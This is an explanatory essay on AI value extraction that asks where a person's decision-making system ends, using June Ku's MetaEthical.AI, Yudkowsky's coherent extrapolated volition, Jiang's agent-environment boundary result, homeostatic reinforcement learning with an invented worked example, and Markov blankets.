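# Where a Human Decision-Making System Ends: Brain, Body, Tools and Other People

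## Why must a method that reads values from a brain say where the person ends?

Value extraction is the attempt to work out what a person values from a physical or behavioural description of them, so that an AI can serve those values. It is part of AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems act reliably in line with human values. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) describes a common goal for an AI serving a single person, which is to satisfy that person's preferences as fully as possible. The paper itself disputes that preferences are basic, but anyone looking for a person's norms or reasons instead would still need to know where to look. The best-known ancestor of value extraction is Eliezer Yudkowsky's proposal in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004) that a very powerful AI should do what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and had grown closer to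 the people they wish they were, wherever those improved wishes agree.

Watching what people choose does not settle what they want. Yudkowsky's example is Fred, who faces two boxes and wants the diamond that one of them holds. He guesses box A and asks for box A, and the diamond is in box B. An AI that hands him box A has respected his request and failed to help him. To do better, it has to separate Fred's belief about the boxes from his preference for the diamond, and the one choice it observed fits many combinations of belief and preference. This is a reason to look behind behaviour, at whatever produces it, and to look there for the person's decision algorithm: a description of a system as beliefs, preferences and a rule that turns them, together with inputs, into choices. (An input is something the system takes in as information about the world, such as a sight or a price.)

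Consider an invented person, Ana, who takes a drug that reduces her appetite. While she is on it, she turns down food she used to want. She has also pledged part of her income to charity, and she relies on a notebook for the amounts and recipients, looking them up each time. She leaves her retirement saving to her employer, which put her into its default scheme, and to her husband, who deals with any decisions that come up. Anyone who wants to read Ana's values off the system that makes her decisions has to say whether the drug, the notebook, the husband and the scheme are part of that system or part of its surroundings. The system's boundary is the line between the physical things that belong to it and those that don't.

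### June Ku's proposal

The problem is easiest to see in MetaEthical.AI, which June Ku released as program code in 2019 and summarised that November in the outline *New MetaEthical.AI Summary and Q&A at UC Berkeley*. Ku wanted to define an ethical goal for an AI precisely enough that a computer could in principle work it out. In practice no computer could, since the method assumes unlimited computation, and Ku concedes that the calculation may be "super-duper exponentially exponential" in its demands. The proposal is therefore best read as a definition of the ideal that a method that needs less computation would approximate. Because Ku spells out every step, the choice of boundary is easier to find than in vaguer proposals.

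Ku begins with a causal model of the world and a causal model of each adult human brain in it. A causal model, a notion Ku takes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, lists variables and states how each depends on the others, so that one can work out the effects of changing one of them. For Ana's brain, the model yields a transition function, which takes the brain's present physical state and whatever reaches it from outside and returns the next state. Ku imagines an oracle that provides these models, and adds that whole brain emulations would probably work too. A whole brain emulation is a computer simulation of a particular brain, detailed enough to behave as that brain would.

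A model of this kind contains neurons and chemical concentrations. It contains no beliefs or preferences, and the next step has to find them. Ku looks for a decision algorithm together with an implementation function, which assigns to each physical state of the brain a state of the algorithm. A certain pattern of firing in Ana's brain might translate as "thinks the bakery is open, would like a pastry". The translation has to pass a test. From any brain state there are two routes to a decision: let the brain run and translate the result, or translate first and let the algorithm run. Both routes must always arrive at the same result. Write T for the brain's transition function, b for its present state and i for what reaches it from outside; write D for the algorithm's own rule, and f and g for the translations of states and inputs. Then a compact way to put the test is

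f(T(b, i)) = D(f(b), g(i))

for every b and every i. Suppose the algorithm has Ana buying the pastry, while the brain, left to run, produces a walk straight past the shop. That algorithm fails.

More than one interpretation will pass. *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025), a mathematical study, starts from the idea that a system can generally be interpreted as an agent in many ways. It bases these interpretations on outward behaviour alone. Ku's method also uses the brain's internal workings, which should rule out some interpretations that behaviour would allow, but hardly all of them.

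So Ku's outline sets criteria for choosing among the remaining algorithms. A good algorithm compresses the brain's transition function into a short description, replacing an enormous table of states and their successors. It is probabilistically coherent, so the degrees of belief it attributes to Ana obey the laws of probability and fit her own picture of what causes what. It is also instrumentally rational, meaning the choices it attributes to her are sensible means to the ends it attributes to her. Ku applies this standard to higher-order preferences too, which are preferences about what to prefer or how to decide. The last criterion is ambition, meaning that an algorithm should explain as much as possible. Ku includes it because an algorithm could be compact, coherent and rational while describing only how Ana picks a seat on the bus.

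The winning algorithm includes a utility function, a rule that gives each outcome a number, higher for outcomes Ana prefers. Ku aims to give the AI her *rational* utility function instead, because the current one includes any mistakes she is making now. The rational function is the one her decision algorithm would reach if it decided better by her own higher-order standards, without changes in value from noise or bias. Ku first tried to extract those standards from the brain and apply them directly, but came to think brains were too messy for that. The final specification instead simulates all possible continuations of Ana and merges the utility functions these future Anas end up with. A continuation gets more weight if its conclusions are better by her standards, if it is still recognisably the same agent, and if it is likely to happen.

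The last step is to combine different people's utility functions. Ana's and her neighbour's functions each use their owner's concepts, so Ku first replaces those concepts with the things in the world they refer to. A social welfare function, a rule for turning many people's preferences into one, then picks out what Ku likens to a centre of gravity among them, and that becomes the AI's goal. One reader pointed out that a ranking of outcomes alone doesn't determine whether a middling outcome is better than a coin flip between the best and the worst. Ku agreed and said the functions would have to cover gambles too.

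### The boundary comes first

Ku draws the boundary before the method begins. The outline opens by taking as given "mathematical models of the world and the adult human brains in it", and Ku says the code's main function likewise receives a world and a set of brains.

The calculation uses a complete causal model of the world, which includes Ana's bloodstream, her notebook and her husband. But the model treats them as part of the world outside her brain, and the method looks for beliefs and preferences only inside the brain. T is the brain's transition function, f translates the brain's states, and i is whatever crosses the brain's edge. Ku uses the criteria to rank different algorithms for one system that somebody has already picked out, not to rank systems.

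The form of the mathematics doesn't require that system to be a brain. Ku's program takes a model of each brain and a model of the world, both from the same general class of causal models. A model of Ana's whole body, of Ana and her notebook, or of Ana and her husband together could take the same form. The program would then search for the best decision algorithm in whichever model it received, though the result might not deserve to be called Ana's values. Ku has described the work as a scaffold in which a critic might replace one philosophical component with another, and the choice of system looks like one of the easier components to replace.

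Coherent extrapolated volition has a similar starting point. Yudkowsky mentions "a complete readout of your brain-state" as one thing the AI might know about a person. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later reference article on the proposal, goes further and identifies what is right, for a given speaker at a given time, with the extrapolated volition of that speaker's brain. Yudkowsky did insist that the extrapolation include Ana's dealings with other people, since they are a predictable part of her life, rather than work out whom she would become if she made her decisions "alone in a padded cell". This puts other people into the simulation of Ana's future but leaves open whether any of them were part of the system that the AI scanned at the start.

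Ku's outline and the later posts and comments refer to brains throughout and don't cover the rest of the body, or where hormones, drugs or tools should go. They include a few remarks about surroundings. In the comments under the outline, Ku observes that one has to simulate a brain's continuation "in some specific circumstance or other" and that the circumstance brings influences of its own. Ku treats these influences on the result as something to correct for.

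The longest exchange on the subject is in the comments on *25 Min Talk on MetaEthical.AI with Questions from Stuart Armstrong* (2021), where one commenter argued that desires function through interaction with an environment, so nobody can read them from the brain alone. The commenter gave the example of a thermostat in which a metal spring opens and closes a switch. Nobody can tell what temperature-related goal the device has without knowing whether the switch leads to a heater or an air conditioner. Similarly, the commenter said, a newly built superintelligence that first met a human with a wire feeding pleasure into the brain might conclude that humans value pleasant brain states. If it first met humans in their ancestral environment, it might conclude that they value nutritious food and healthy babies, even though the brains would be basically the same.

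Ku answered with a theory of meaning. On this theory, the simplest systems with beliefs and desires refer only to their own sensory states. A more complex system comes to refer to outside things through certain kinds of reasoning, for instance about "the cause of this and that sensory state". What a thought picks out depends on the world, but the rule by which it picks things out, which philosophers call an intension, does not, and Ku wants to explain thinking and behaviour through processes inside the brain. If Ku is right, we can leave the heater and the air conditioner outside the system and still read its desires. The theory helps less with Ana's drug, which changes the processes that Ku relies on to fix the content of her desires. It also doesn't settle whether a chemical that alters the thinker is part of the thinker.

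Ku was trying to define beliefs, meaning and rational value in code, and "brain" was a natural name for the place where those things happen. It would therefore be unfair to treat Ku's silence as a considered claim that Ana ends at her skull. But the definition still needs a boundary, and the one it has is the brain.

### Four places to draw the line

The narrowest main candidate is the brain alone. Under this choice, Ana's drug is an outside chemical that acts as a parameter, a quantity that changes how a system responds without being processed as information. The notebook is something she looks at, and her husband and employer are part of her environment, like the weather.

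The next candidate is the brain together with the rest of the body, including the gut, the hormones and the fat reserves. This system also includes the drug circulating in Ana's blood, but not the packet in her bathroom cabinet.

A wider boundary includes the tools Ana depends on. The notebook is then part of the system's state, meaning what the system stores from one moment to the next, rather than an input. Her pledge would be in the system even while she slept, and on days when she could not have named a single recipient. Some philosophers say something similar about Otto, a man with a failing memory in a well-known thought experiment, who they say keeps his beliefs in his notebook.

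The widest candidate adds other people and the institutions they run. For Ana's retirement savings, it contains two people and a payroll department. This larger system may well be what determines how much she saves, but it is less obvious that a utility function read from it would be hers.

### Four questions to keep apart

Arguments for one boundary or another often draw on facts that bear on a different issue. Of Ana's notebook, for example, one might ask:

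- Does it influence what she chooses?
- Is it part of the system that makes the choice?
- Could an AI learn about her values by reading it?
- Should the pledge in it count as something she values?

The questions are easy to confuse partly because a person could reasonably answer yes to each of them here, but in other cases the answers differ.

Rain influences whether Ana walks to work, but nobody thinks that rain is part of the system that decides. If influence were enough to make something a part, Ana's decision-making system would include most of the world. Someone who argues that hormones or husbands belong inside must therefore explain which kinds of influence make something a part, as well as show that they affect what she does. Likewise, someone who wants to keep the drug outside can't do so by calling it a mere influence, since Ana's own neurons influence her choices too.

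Evidence about a system can also come from well outside it. An AI might learn a good deal from Ana's bank statements about how much she cares for her charities, though the statements are not part of her. In the 2021 exchange, the commenter urged a shift from reading preferences out of the brain to inferring them from "all sorts of human-related data". Ku replied that a practical version of the AI could well work that way, provided it also had an accurate concept of what its guesses approximate. That condition is sensible, and it shows why collecting more data does not remove the boundary problem. An AI with every record of Ana's life would still need to know which system's preferences to infer from those records.

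Whether something is part of a person and whether it should count towards what that person wants are separate questions, though they are easily confused. In one of Yudkowsky's examples, Fred decides to kill Steve. Fred tells himself that Steve is a danger to others, but an inspection of his mind shows that this is a rationalisation and that he hates Steve. Fred also believes that hatred is never a proper reason to kill, and he would look back on the plan with horror if he felt less of it. The hatred is in Fred's brain and drives his choice, but Yudkowsky still leaves the killing out of Fred's volition.

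Yudkowsky's other example is a six-month-old infant. An AI that extrapolated the infant's wishes from its mind alone might find no wish to grow into a human adult. Yudkowsky says that expectation comes from genes and parents. A method that extrapolated each individual's wishes separately would ignore everything outside the infant unless the infant's extrapolated wishes called for it, and the infant might end up as a very strange kind of mind. Yudkowsky thinks this would take a philosophy to a disastrous extreme, though he grants that the moral answer is not obvious and that a later civilisation might disagree with him. He uses the case to argue against building an AI on individual wishes, and in the same passage he asks how one would define an "individual" at all. He would rather start with the billions of people who exist today and let their combined verdict decide whether to include others,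 such as chimpanzees.

Something inside Fred doesn't count toward what he wants, and something outside the infant may count toward what the infant wants. We can't draw either conclusion from a map of which parts belong to which system, however accurate it is.

Ana's pension raises all four questions. The default scheme influences how much she saves, since she would probably save a different amount if her employer had set a different default. Whether the scheme is part of the system that makes the decision depends on where the boundary is. Her payslips are poor evidence of what she wants for her old age, because she never chose the figure printed on them. She might say that this figure, or her husband's dislike of risky investments, should count among her own values, because she trusts him and handed the matter over on purpose. But she might also be surprised to learn that an AI had mistaken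 his caution for hers.

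## How do the extracted values change when the boundary moves?

Suppose an AI watches Ana on several afternoons when she has a little money to spend on either a snack or an extra donation. She buys the snack when she has missed lunch and donates when she has eaten well. On the appetite drug, she donates even if she missed lunch. Two people could agree on all of this, and on the physiology behind it, but disagree about whether Ana's values changed between afternoons. This is because they drew the boundary in different places and so gave her hunger different roles in explaining her choices.

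### Input, parameter and state

In Ku's test, the transition function T takes a system's present state b and its input i. The input counts as information, so Ku's translation has to give it a content, such as "the bakery is open". A parameter θ has no such content but determines which transition function the system has, so it can be written as a subscript, as in T_θ(b, i). If the system is Ana's brain, a sedative in her blood is a parameter, because it slows her reaction to whatever she hears without giving her any information.

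Ana's energy reserves can take any of these roles. If the boundary is around her whole body, the reserves are part of b, because her body carries them from one hour to the next. If the boundary is around her brain, the reserves are outside it, but nerves and hormones carry information about them to the brain, which can use it as an input. If the boundary is around just the part of the brain that weighs up options, the same hormones might only make food look better, and so act as a parameter.

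Mathematics alone doesn't determine whether a quantity is an input or a parameter. Ana's choice can be written as C(h, o), a single rule with two inputs, where h is the level of her reserves and o is the set of options in front of her. It can also be written as C_h(o), a separate rule for each level of reserves, with the options as the only input. Both describe the same choices, but a value extraction method would treat them differently. If h is an input, a change in h gives Ana new information and leaves her utility function the same. If h is a parameter, the same change gives her a new rule, and a method that infers her utility function from the rule may produce a different one.

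Experiments can help a little in telling inputs from parameters, because people should use information only where it is relevant. In *Predicting Hunger* (1998), participants chose between fruit and junk food that they would receive a week later, and their hunger when choosing significantly affected their choice. Hunger now is a poor guide to hunger a week later, so it looks more like a parameter here. But *Predicting Hunger* linked the result to an "empathy gap", in which people in one bodily state misjudge what they will want in another. That misjudgment might be a mistaken belief, in which case hunger would be an input that people rely on too much.

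Gupta (2024) suggests in *The Agent-Environment Boundary* that the distinction between an agent's observations and its actions can also change over time, as the agent gains control of its environment. For example, Ana noticed her appetite before she had the drug, and now she can alter it by taking a pill.

### Jiang's result on value functions

The clearest formal result on moving the boundary comes from reinforcement learning, in which an artificial agent learns from experience to collect as much reward as it can. Reward is a number the agent receives after each action. A policy is a rule that picks an action in each situation, and a value function forecasts reward. The most important value function, Q\*, gives the total reward to expect if the agent takes a given action in a given situation and follows an optimal policy afterwards, with later rewards counting for less. *On Value Functions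 and the Agent-Environment Boundary* (Jiang, 2019) pointed out that Q\* is uniquely defined only once someone has specified where the agent begins, although the classical theory treats it as unique.

His main example is a program that learns to play a video game from the screen. Programmers often shrink the image before it reaches the learning network. One can count the shrinking as the agent's first step or as the environment's last, and the program runs identically either way. But Q\* assigns values to full-size screens if the shrinking is part of the agent, and to shrunken screens if it is part of the environment. Two full-size screens with different values may shrink to the same image.

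Jiang also gives a much smaller example. An agent meets situation A or situation B, each half the time, and has only one available action. The action gives a reward of 1 in A and 0 in B, so Q\* is 1 for A and 0 for B. If a processing step erases the difference between A and B, and that step counts as part of the environment, the agent faces a single situation in which its action gives a reward of 1 half the time, so Q\* is 0.5. A learner that cannot distinguish A from B cannot find out which of these two descriptions of its problem is right.

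The best policy and the best attainable score depend on the boundary too. Take a program that has to predict simulated coin tosses. If the environment's state includes the computer's random number generator, each result is already fixed when the program predicts it, and the optimal policy for that state is right every time. If the state includes only what the program can see, the optimal policy is right half the time. The average reward that a given policy actually earns doesn't depend on the boundary, because it can be measured by running the policy many times, without choosing a boundary.

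This causes a problem for learning from demonstrations, which is close to what an AI does when it learns from watching people. Jiang describes a task that ends in a lottery, where good play earlier on raises the chance of winning. He then redescribes the lottery as a random arrival in one of two final states, each with its own winning move. An expert that can see which state it has reached always wins, however it played before. It therefore has no reason to play well earlier, and its demonstrations can be useless to a learner that cannot tell the final states apart. An AI would also infer the wrong goals from the expert's early moves if it assumed that the expert saw no more than the learner did.

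Jiang proposes a remedy he calls boundary-invariant analysis. Mathematical guarantees for learning algorithms usually assume that the functions the learner can choose from include Q\* or a close approximation of it. In the example with A and B, suppose the learner can choose only the function that assigns 0.5 to everything. If A and B count as one situation, that function equals Q\*, and the standard theorem guarantees an average reward of 0.5. If they count as two, the assumption fails, and a version of the theorem that tolerates such errors guarantees only −0.5. The agent has one action and earns 0.5 on average in either case, so the gap between the guarantees comes entirely from the description.

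To avoid this, Jiang states his assumptions using only the outputs of the learner's available functions, averaged over situations that its policies would bring about. A function now has to be right only on average, not about A and B separately, and it must meet a further condition that lets the learner find it by ordinary curve fitting. The constant 0.5 meets these conditions wherever one draws the boundary. Jiang then proves a guarantee for Fitted Q-Iteration, an algorithm that repeatedly fits new estimates to its data. With enough data and rounds of fitting, it learns a policy that does nearly as well as the policy based on a function that meets his conditions. This guarantee is the same under every boundary.

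So Jiang's analysis rescues the claim that a learner will perform well, but it doesn't give Q\* a single meaning. Jiang doesn't suggest abandoning boundary-dependent analyses, which are easier to work with. His analysis also takes as given the set of functions the learner can choose from and the reward signal. The reward signal matters more for Ana. A value function predicts how much reward is coming, whereas the "values" in value extraction are closer to what makes something rewarding. Jiang holds the reward fixed and moves the boundary across an information-processing step. An AI trying to work out what Ana wants isn't given the reward signal, and the boundary it has to place may run through the mechanism that produces that signal.

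### Reward from the body

Reinforcement learning has no settled view of whether the machinery that produces reward belongs inside the agent. *On the Convergence of Bounded Agents* (2023), a theoretical paper, allows either a reward function inside the agent or a reward that arrives as part of what the agent observes. A forum post, *The definition of self*, quotes Sutton and Barto's standard textbook as saying that the boundary usually lies closer to the agent than the edge of the body does. A person's muscles, skeleton and sense organs then count as environment. *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, by Singh, Lewis and colleagues, extends this to motivation. It divides an animal into an agent that only makes decisions and an "internal environment" that carries them out and sends back rewards. On their account, all of an animal's reward signals come from inside the animal but outside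 the agent.

A model of hunger shows what this choice does to Ana. Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, start from homeostasis, the tendency of living things to keep quantities such as temperature and blood sugar within narrow limits. For each quantity there is a setpoint, the level that the organism acts to keep. Drive is the distance of the body's present state from its setpoints. With one quantity, and in the simplest version of the model, this is

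D(H) = |H\* − H|

where H is the present level and H\* the setpoint. If an outcome changes the level by K, its reward is the reduction in drive:

r = D(H) − D(H + K)

Food is therefore rewarding to a hungry animal and punishing to one that is already full, because it pushes the level past the setpoint.

Keramati and Gutkin prove that seeking this kind of reward amounts to keeping the body stable. Let γ, a number between 0 and 1, be the weight an animal gives to the next moment relative to the present one. Adding up the rewards along a path that leads from a starting level H₀ to the setpoint, most of the terms combine, which leaves

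total reward = D(H₀) − (1 − γ) × total drive along the way

with both totals discounting later moments. The animal can't change where it started, so the plan that earns the most reward is also the one that keeps the body closest to its setpoint. If γ were exactly 1, the second term would vanish, and the animal would be indifferent between a short path home and one that nearly killed it. Keramati and Gutkin offer this as a reason for animals to prefer rewards sooner.

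Keramati and Gutkin say that their model covers only rewards with a regulatory system behind them, and they leave social rewards to future work. They assume a fixed setpoint, though they suggest that one that adapts to experience might help explain obesity and addiction. Some theorists doubt that bodies have setpoints at all, and think that a stable weight may just be the point at which opposing processes balance. Keramati and Gutkin answer that one can always rewrite such a system as if it had a setpoint. That is enough to predict behaviour, but if Ana's body works this way, an AI searching it for her target might find no stored target.

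### A snack or a donation

The following numbers are invented. Ana's setpoint is 100 units of energy, and a snack adds 15. Donating the money is worth 6 to her whatever her energy level. That 6 is an addition to Keramati and Gutkin's model, which doesn't supply a value for giving because giving has no setpoint. The drug lowers her setpoint to 90. Evidence on whether real appetite drugs work this way has to come from the trials.

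| Afternoon | Energy level | Setpoint | Drive before snack | Drive after snack | Worth of snack | Worth of giving | Ana's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missed lunch | 80 | 100 | 20 | 5 | 15 | 6 | Eats |
| Good lunch | 98 | 100 | 2 | 13 | −11 | 6 | Gives |
| Missed lunch, on the drug | 80 | 90 | 10 | 5 | 5 | 6 | Gives |

Without the drug, Ana eats when her level is below 89.5 and gives when it is above that. With the drug, she switches at 79.5. The table uses the simplest version of the model, in which a snack is worth 15 to her at both level 80 and level 60. In Keramati and Gutkin's preferred version, food is worth more the hungrier the animal is, which fits experiments in which hungrier rats work harder for food.

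An observer who knew nothing about Ana's energy level would see her preferences change during the day. Researchers face the same difficulty when they use inverse reinforcement learning to infer an animal's reward function from its behaviour. The inference is already uncertain because infinitely many reward functions may fit the same behaviour, as *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes. *Multi-intention Inverse Q-learning for Interpretable Behavior Representation* (2023) describes earlier work suggesting that animals' goals shift with fatigue, satiation and curiosity, and presents a method that allows for this by letting the inferred reward function vary over time. *Learning Reusable Behavioral Motifs for Continuous Animal Behavior Modeling* (2025) also recovers rewards that vary over time. These methods may be the sensible choice for researchers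 who cannot measure satiation. For Ana, though, a single fixed formula covers both drug-free afternoons once it includes her energy level, so a reward function that seems to change may be a fixed one that is missing a bodily variable.

*Modeling long-term nutritional behaviors using deep homeostatic reinforcement learning* (Yoshida, Arikawa and colleagues, 2024) describes a similar case, in which changing a simulated animal's body or its motivation had similar effects on its diet. The four-legged animal learned to walk to red and blue food, which supplied two nutrients. Its reward came from inside its body, based on its nutrient levels, which were also an input to its control network. In one experiment, the body held the red nutrient constant and discarded any excess, and the animal ate without regard to how much red it was getting. The researchers then restored the normal metabolism and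 gave shortfalls and surpluses of blue up to sixteen times the weight of red in the animal's drive, which moved its diet towards the same pattern. Someone who saw only what the animal ate could explain its indifference to red by its metabolism or by its motivation, depending on whether they placed the metabolism inside or outside the decision-making system.

An outcome can also have a different value for the body than for the brain. Keramati and Gutkin discuss an experiment in which thirsty animals that had learned to peck a key for water were given a new key. For some animals, the new key delivered water to the mouth, and they learned to peck it until they had had enough. For others, it delivered the same amount directly into the stomach, and they never learned to peck it, although the water would have relieved their thirst just as well. Keramati and Gutkin propose that the brain estimates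 K from taste and feel instead of waiting for digestion, so water that the animal can't taste produces no reward. On this account, if Ana's brain mistook a calorie-free sweet for her usual snack, the sweet would be worth 15 to her at level 80 but would leave her at level 80. An AI that inferred her wants from her brain's reward signals might give her the sweet, while one that counted her whole body as the system would give her something with calories.

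We also can't tell what the drug has done to Ana just from the fact that she eats less. In a mathematical appendix on overeating, Keramati and Gutkin give tasty food a bonus reward on top of the reward for reducing drive. They show that when drive is the square of the distance from the setpoint, the bonus has exactly the same effect on behaviour as a higher setpoint or a body that underestimates its own reserves. The same reasoning works in reverse for a drug that reduces appetite, which might lower Ana's target by 10, make her reserves seem 10 higher than they are, or make food less pleasant. In the table's simple model, the first two lead to the same choices at every energy level. But of those two, only the lower target could count as a change in what she wants, because misreading her reserves is a mistake.

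### What an AI would do for her

The conclusions below are inferences from the numbers in the table, under three ways of drawing the boundary. None of these researchers asks how an AI should look after Ana.

If the boundary includes her body, her energy level is part of her state, and on the two afternoons without the drug she has the same values in different conditions. Her utility function also ranks an energy level of 98 above one of 80, whether or not anyone offers her a snack. An AI serving these values would try to prevent hunger, for instance by making sure she has time for lunch.

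The drug is harder to place, even with the body inside. If Ana wants to be at 100, the drug changes her values by replacing that target with 90, and an AI serving the original target would keep her off the drug or go on feeding her. If she instead wants to be close to her setpoint, wherever it is, then the setpoint is one more bodily quantity and the drug leaves her values unchanged. In that case, the AI should give her the drug and send the money to charity. At level 80 the drug cuts her drive from 20 to 10, which is worth 10 by Keramati and Gutkin's formula, and giving the money away adds 6, for a total of 16. The snack without the drug is worth 15. That seems a poor way to treat someone who has missed lunch, although people do take such drugs on purpose, to stop wanting food that they would rather not want.

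If the body is outside the boundary, the brain reads hunger as an input. Ana prefers the snack when she believes her reserves are low and the donation when she believes they are not. Her values are again the same on both afternoons without the drug, but now her information differs. An AI would feed her when she is hungry. It would have less reason to prevent the hunger, because her choices in the table show what she prefers at each energy level, not which level she prefers to be at. To learn that, it would need to see her do something like pack a lunch before she is hungry.

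Animals prepare for bodily needs in advance. Keramati and Gutkin describe an experiment in which animals received the same signal before a daily injection of alcohol, which lowers body temperature. Over eight days the drop in temperature gradually disappeared. On the ninth day the animals got the signal without the alcohol, and their temperature rose above normal because their bodies had already begun to compensate. If the boundary includes the body, the system has learned to defend its temperature, but if it includes only the deliberating part of the brain, the warming happens in the environment and may reveal nothing about what the agent wants.

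If hunger is an input, the drug probably gives Ana's brain false information. The signal indicates a 10-unit shortfall when, by her ordinary setpoint, the shortfall is 20. She is like Yudkowsky's Fred, who asked for the wrong box because he was mistaken about where the diamond was. Her values haven't changed, and an AI that served her informed preferences would give her the snack even though she asked to donate. This assumes the signal represents her reserves. If it represents only how far she is from her current setpoint, it is accurate, and the AI should let her donate.

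If the boundary contains only the deliberating part of Ana's brain, and hunger is a parameter, her values are different on each of these afternoons. The snack is worth 15 to her, then −11, then 5. An AI that serves whatever values she has at the moment would give her the snack on the first afternoon and donate on the other two. It would have no grounds for calling any of these choices a mistake, because she has no fixed preference that a choice could contradict. It also couldn't use her values to decide whether to offer the pill, because she wants the snack when she is hungry and wants to donate once she has taken the pill.

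The AI shouldn't break the tie by comparing the numbers across Ana's different utility functions. A hungry Ana who gets her snack scores 15, and a well-fed Ana who gives her money away scores 6, so the AI would do best by making her miss lunch. If her body is inside the boundary, making her miss lunch gains nothing, because letting her fall from 95 to 80 subtracts 15 and the snack only adds it back.

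## Can a formal rule find the boundary?

An AI would treat Ana differently under different boundaries, so a rule that draws the line without anyone's judgment would help. Ku's method already assumes a complete causal model of the world, in which Ana's neurons, her blood, her notebook and the street outside would all be variables. A rule could take that model and return the variables that make up her decision-making system. *A coarse-graining account of individuality* counts 2ⁿ − 2 ways to divide n variables into a system and an environment, which is 1,048,574 ways for only 20 variables. A useful rule has to favour a few of these divisions, for reasons related to what Ana wants.

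### Markov blankets

The best-known candidate is the Markov blanket, a set of variables that, once known, makes what lies inside it statistically independent of what lies outside. With m for the inside, e for the outside and b for the blanket,

P(m, e | b) = P(m | b) × P(e | b)

Someone who knows b learns nothing more about the inside from the outside, or vice versa.

In an example with invented numbers, it rains on half of all mornings. Ana's kitchen window looks wet on 90% of rainy mornings and 10% of dry ones, and it is her only information about the weather. She expects rain on 80% of the mornings when the window looks wet and 20% of the mornings when it looks dry. Overall she expects rain on 74% of rainy mornings and 26% of dry ones, so her expectation is evidence about the weather. But if we know that the window looks wet, the chance that she expects rain is 80% whether or not it is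 raining. Her expectation affects the world only through her actions, such as picking up an umbrella. The window's appearance and her actions therefore form a blanket around her expectation.

Philosophers have used Markov blankets to argue both for and against the idea that minds extend beyond the body. Jakob Hohwy has argued that the mind stops at the blanket formed by the senses and muscles, because the brain can only infer what lies beyond it. Andy Clark, who co-created the example of Otto and his notebook, thinks organisms can reshape their blankets, so that one may form around a person and a tool together.

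The formula can't settle this, because it is true of both blankets. Suppose a charity writes to Ana with its bank details. She copies them into her notebook, and later an image of the page forms in her eye, she thinks of the charity, types an instruction to her bank, and the payment goes out. The image and her typing form a blanket around her thought, screening it off from everything else in this chain. The letter and the payment form a blanket around a larger system that contains her notebook, her eye, her thought and her fingers. In fact every set of variables in a causal model has a blanket, even a set that combines Ana's left hemisphere with her neighbour's boiler. The blanket consists of the direct causes of the set's members, their direct effects, and the other direct causes of those effects.

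Some theorists build the existence of many Markov blankets into their theory. *Agency in the Age of AI* (Swarup, 2025) describes a proposal by Ramstead and colleagues in which organisms maintain the boundaries of cognition at several scales of space and time at once. Swarup finds the approach promising but hard to apply beyond the simplest agents and environments. It would also give an AI several nested candidates for what counts as Ana, from a patch of her cortex up to her household, and the AI would still have to choose which one to serve.

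Ana's drug is also a problem for a boundary at the senses and muscles. It reaches her brain through her blood, so knowing what her eyes, ears and muscles are doing doesn't make her brain independent of the rest of her body. Adding the level of the drug in her blood to the blanket fixes this, but the formula is the same whether a blanket variable informs her or changes how she responds to information. Her past causes a similar problem. If she remembers the charity whose name she wrote down last week, her memory and her notebook remain correlated while her eyes are shut, because both go back to the same afternoon. A blanket made only of her present sensations and movements doesn't remove that correlation.

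In *The Emperor's New Markov Blankets*, Bruineberg, Dolega and colleagues (2020) object to inferring a physical border from a statistical model. They distinguish two kinds of Markov blanket. A Pearl blanket is a tool for reasoning about a model's variables, while a Friston blanket is supposed to be a real edge between an organism and its surroundings. The second kind comes from neuroscientist Karl Friston's free-energy principle, which holds that living things persist by keeping their sensory states unsurprising. Bruineberg and colleagues think that Pearl blankets have good empirical support but can support few philosophical conclusions, and that Friston blankets can support such conclusions only with strong theoretical assumptions. Baltieri (2021), one of the four authors, adds in a summary with the same title that the conclusions about what exists need extra metaphysical premises.

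Whether Ana's notebook entry is part of her thought's Markov blanket depends on what the modeller includes, even if nothing about Ana changes. If the modeller leaves the image in her eye out of the causal model, the entry becomes the direct cause of her thought and so joins the blanket. If the modeller puts the image back, the entry is outside the blanket again.

In *A continuity of Markov blanket interpretations under the Free Energy Principle*, Seth, Korbak and Tschantz (2022) accept the warning but think the distinction is too sharp, and propose a continuum from the instrumental reading to the realist one. They may well be right that some blankets follow physical structure more closely than others. The surface of a cell is a better candidate for a real border than the edge of the set containing Ana's left hemisphere and the boiler. But then the physical structure determines the boundary,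 and we would need a separate argument that this boundary is the right one for reading values.

### What would act differently?

Causal tests examine how a system would behave if the world worked differently. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions had different effects. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe is very good at reducing the flow of water, but it isn't an agent, because it would be the same size if the pipe were wider.

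Their basic example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. It chooses to go left or right, and because of some ice it ends up where it meant to go only 75% of the time. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9. By going right, the mouse gets the cheese with probability

0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7

and by going left, with probability 0.3. If the experimenters usually put the cheese on the left instead, and the mouse has had time to learn this, it should go left. It should also go left if the cheese stays where it was but the ice becomes so slippery that the mouse usually ends up on the wrong side. These changes in policy are the evidence that the mouse is an agent.

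The method can also separate ends from means. Each variable in the model, such as the mouse's position, has a "mechanism" variable that determines how it responds to its causes. An experimenter changes one mechanism at a time, makes sure the mouse can find out, and checks whether its decision rule changes. If the mouse's position no longer affected whether it got cheese, the mouse would stop adjusting to the ice, so it wanted the position only as a means. The mouse adjusts to where the cheese is even though nothing further in the model depends on the cheese, so the cheese is an end. Kenton and colleagues prove that their procedure identifies the correct agents, decisions and goals under certain assumptions. Two of these are hard to meet with a human subject: every agent makes the best choice in every situation, and the experimenter can set each mechanism to any rule.

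The procedure could still be useful for inferring Ana's values. Suppose someone tells her that her usual snack now contains no calories. If she stops buying it when she is hungry, she probably wanted it for the energy. If she keeps buying it, she may want the taste. Her reason for buying the snack is closer to what an AI needs to know than anything a Markov blanket provides.

The test is less helpful for deciding which things are parts of Ana, because something can be part of an agent without being an agent itself. Ana adapts when she learns that a charity has closed, but her notebook keeps listing it until she crosses it out, and her drug doesn't adapt either. Most of her individual neurons would probably also fail the test if each were taken alone, yet nearly everyone would count them as parts of her.

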